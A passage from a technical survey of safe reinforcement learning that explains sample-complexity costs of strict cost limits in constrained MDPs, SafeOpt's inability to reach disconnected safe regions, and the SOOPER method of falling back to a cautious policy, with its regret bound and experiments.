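samples. The first number applies if the returned policy may exceed the cost limit by $\varepsilon$, and is the same as for a task with no limit. The second applies if the returned policy must respect the limit exactly. The symbol $\zeta$ is the slack, the distance between the limit and the expected cost of the most cautious policy. Its largest possible value is $1/(1-\gamma)$.

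The slack matters because a learner with imperfect estimates has to aim below the limit by some margin $m$. One way to create that margin is to follow the most cautious policy in a share $m/\zeta$ of runs and the best policy in the rest. This lowers the expected cost by at least $m$. The most cautious policy might earn nothing, so the return can fall by as much as

$$\frac{m}{\zeta} \cdot \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

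To keep this below $\varepsilon$, the margin can be at most $\varepsilon\,\zeta(1-\gamma)$, and the cost estimates must be at least that accurate. The factor $\zeta(1-\gamma)$ is the slack as a share of its largest possible value. Estimation errors shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, so the number of samples needed grows as the inverse square of that share. If the slack is half its maximum, the learner needs four times as many samples as it would if small violations were allowed. If the slack is a tenth of its maximum, the learner needs 100 times as many, and if it is a hundredth, 10,000 times as many.

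Vaswani and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches the second number, so no algorithm can avoid the extra samples in the worst case. The result is useless when the budget is zero, as under strict safety. Constraint costs can't be negative, so even the most cautious policy has no slack, and the required number of samples is infinite. Strict safety therefore needs knowledge that doesn't come from samples, such as a proven bound on the disturbances.

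In these results, the limit applies only to the policy the learner returns. During learning, the learner draws its samples from a simulator, where it can try any action in any state. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) removes the simulator and finds the same pattern for episodes of $H$ steps. Learning takes $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples if small violations are allowed and $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ if not. The limit again applies to the returned policy. When small violations are allowed, that policy is a mixture of all the policies used in training, and a mixture can satisfy the limit even if some of those policies exceed it.

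The factor $1/\zeta^2$ also appears outside the discounted setting, in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025), where the learner maximises its average reward per step and again tightens the limit to allow for errors. With several limits, *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) measures slack at the limit with the least room, under the policy that maximises that room, so one tight limit can greatly increase the number of samples needed to learn the whole task.

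### An optimum out of reach

In the linear bandit, the safe actions form a single convex region, and data from one part help show that the rest is safe. In other tasks, the safe region may have several separate parts. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) developed SafeOpt in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* to tune settings when every setting tried must perform above a safety threshold. They applied it to film recommendation and electrical stimulation of the spinal cord. SafeOpt assumes that similar settings perform similarly, and uses this to judge settings it hasn't tried.

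In a simplified example without noise, a machine has one setting, $u$, and its performance changes by at most 1 for each unit of $u$. Any performance of 0 or more is safe. At $u = 0$ the engineers measure a performance of 2, so every setting between −2 and 2 must be safe. The learner tries $u = 2$, measures 2 again, and can now safely try settings up to 4.

Suppose the true performance peaks at 3 when $u = 1$, falls to 0 at $u = 4$, stays negative until $u = 6$, and then climbs to 5 at $u = 11$. At $u = 4$ the learner measures 0, so it can't certify any setting beyond that as safe. It settles on $u = 1$ and never finds the better setting at 11, which is also safe. More data can't help, because the learner isn't allowed to make the only measurements that would be informative.

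SafeOpt's guarantee therefore compares the learner with the best setting it can reach from the starting point under the safety constraint, which is 3 in the example. The average loss relative to that setting goes to zero, but the learner still loses 2 in every round relative to the best safe setting, or about 2 million in a million rounds. This permanent loss comes from a small safe set, and a bound that uses the reachable optimum for comparison doesn't show it.

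If a trial can be interrupted, the learner can test settings that it couldn't certify as safe beforehand, including ones in separate safe regions. *GoSafe* (2021) points out that engineers can watch a robot's state during a trial and switch to a safe backup policy if danger is near. SafeOpt can't do this because it only sees the result at the end of a trial. Engineers do need a backup policy that works from wherever the trial has taken the robot.

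### Learning with a conservative fallback

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) also relies on a backup policy, and it bounds the regret over the whole of learning. Its method, SOOPER, sets a limit $d$ on the expected discounted cost of every policy used during training. It starts from a cautious policy that engineers have trained on recorded data or in a simulator. SOOPER hands control to this policy instead of projecting unsafe actions.

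Before each action, the method adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the total is below $d$, the system takes the action. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over, and the safety proof assumes that it stays in control until the episode ends.

Suppose the cost limit is 5 and the episode has already used 2. The model predicts that taking some action and then following the cautious policy will cost another 2.5, and it adds 0.8 because it has little data there. The total is 5.3, so the cautious policy takes over. After more episodes, the addition for uncertainty might fall to 0.3, making the total 4.8, and the same action is then allowed.

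SOOPER trains its main policy on a learned model. A simulated episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over, and the main policy receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would get from there. Training therefore favors avoiding the takeover whenever the main policy can safely get more reward. SOOPER also adds a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, which enlarges the range of policies it can certify. Several earlier methods enlarged that range first, without regard to reward, and had guarantees only for the final policy.

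The comparator is the best policy within the cost limit under the true dynamics. Over $N$ episodes, Wendl and colleagues bound the regret, with high probability, by

$$O\left(\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}\right)$$

where $\Gamma$ is the most that about $N\log N$ observations could reveal about the dynamics. It grows slowly if the dynamics are smooth and simple, and the bound is then close to $\sqrt{N}$. If $\Gamma$ grew as fast as $N^{1/7}$, the bound would be proportional to $N$ and would no longer show any learning. It is also very loose for realistic numbers of episodes. With a million episodes and $\Gamma = 10$, and constants left out, it comes to about 3.2 million, or more than 3 per episode.

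The proof assumes normally distributed noise and smooth dynamics, with known bounds on how quickly the dynamics, reward and cost can change. The model's error estimates must also be correct with high probability. The cautious policy must stay within the limit under every model that is plausible at the start. This may be the hardest condition to meet in practice, because a policy built with an inaccurate simulator could seem safe when it isn't.

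Wendl and colleagues also assume that the comparator's expected cost is strictly below the limit, though it may be arbitrarily close. Taken literally, this means the constraint doesn't reduce the return, for much the same reason as in the linear bandit. If a policy over the limit earned more than the comparator, the learner could follow it in a small share of episodes and still stay within the limit. For tasks where safety does lower the return, it makes more sense to read the comparator as the best policy under a very slightly lower limit.

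Simulated experiments compared SOOPER on five tasks with SAILR, which also hands control to a backup policy, and with two methods that don't guarantee safety during training. All four methods started from the same cautious policy, which came from a model with the wrong dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on every task, and no other method that did so had a clearly higher return. It also stayed within the limit on a pole-balancing task with camera images as input, and on a navigation task where the cautious policy came from 2 million recorded steps.

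The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that made 60 control decisions per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cautious policy came from a simulator. In five training runs, the car roughly doubled that policy's reward and kept its measured cost within the limit.

These experiments used groups of neural networks, whose error estimates are unproven. The race-car test also doesn't show how much longer safe learning takes, because Wendl and colleagues compared the trained car with its cautious starting policy, not with a learner that was free to hit the tyres.
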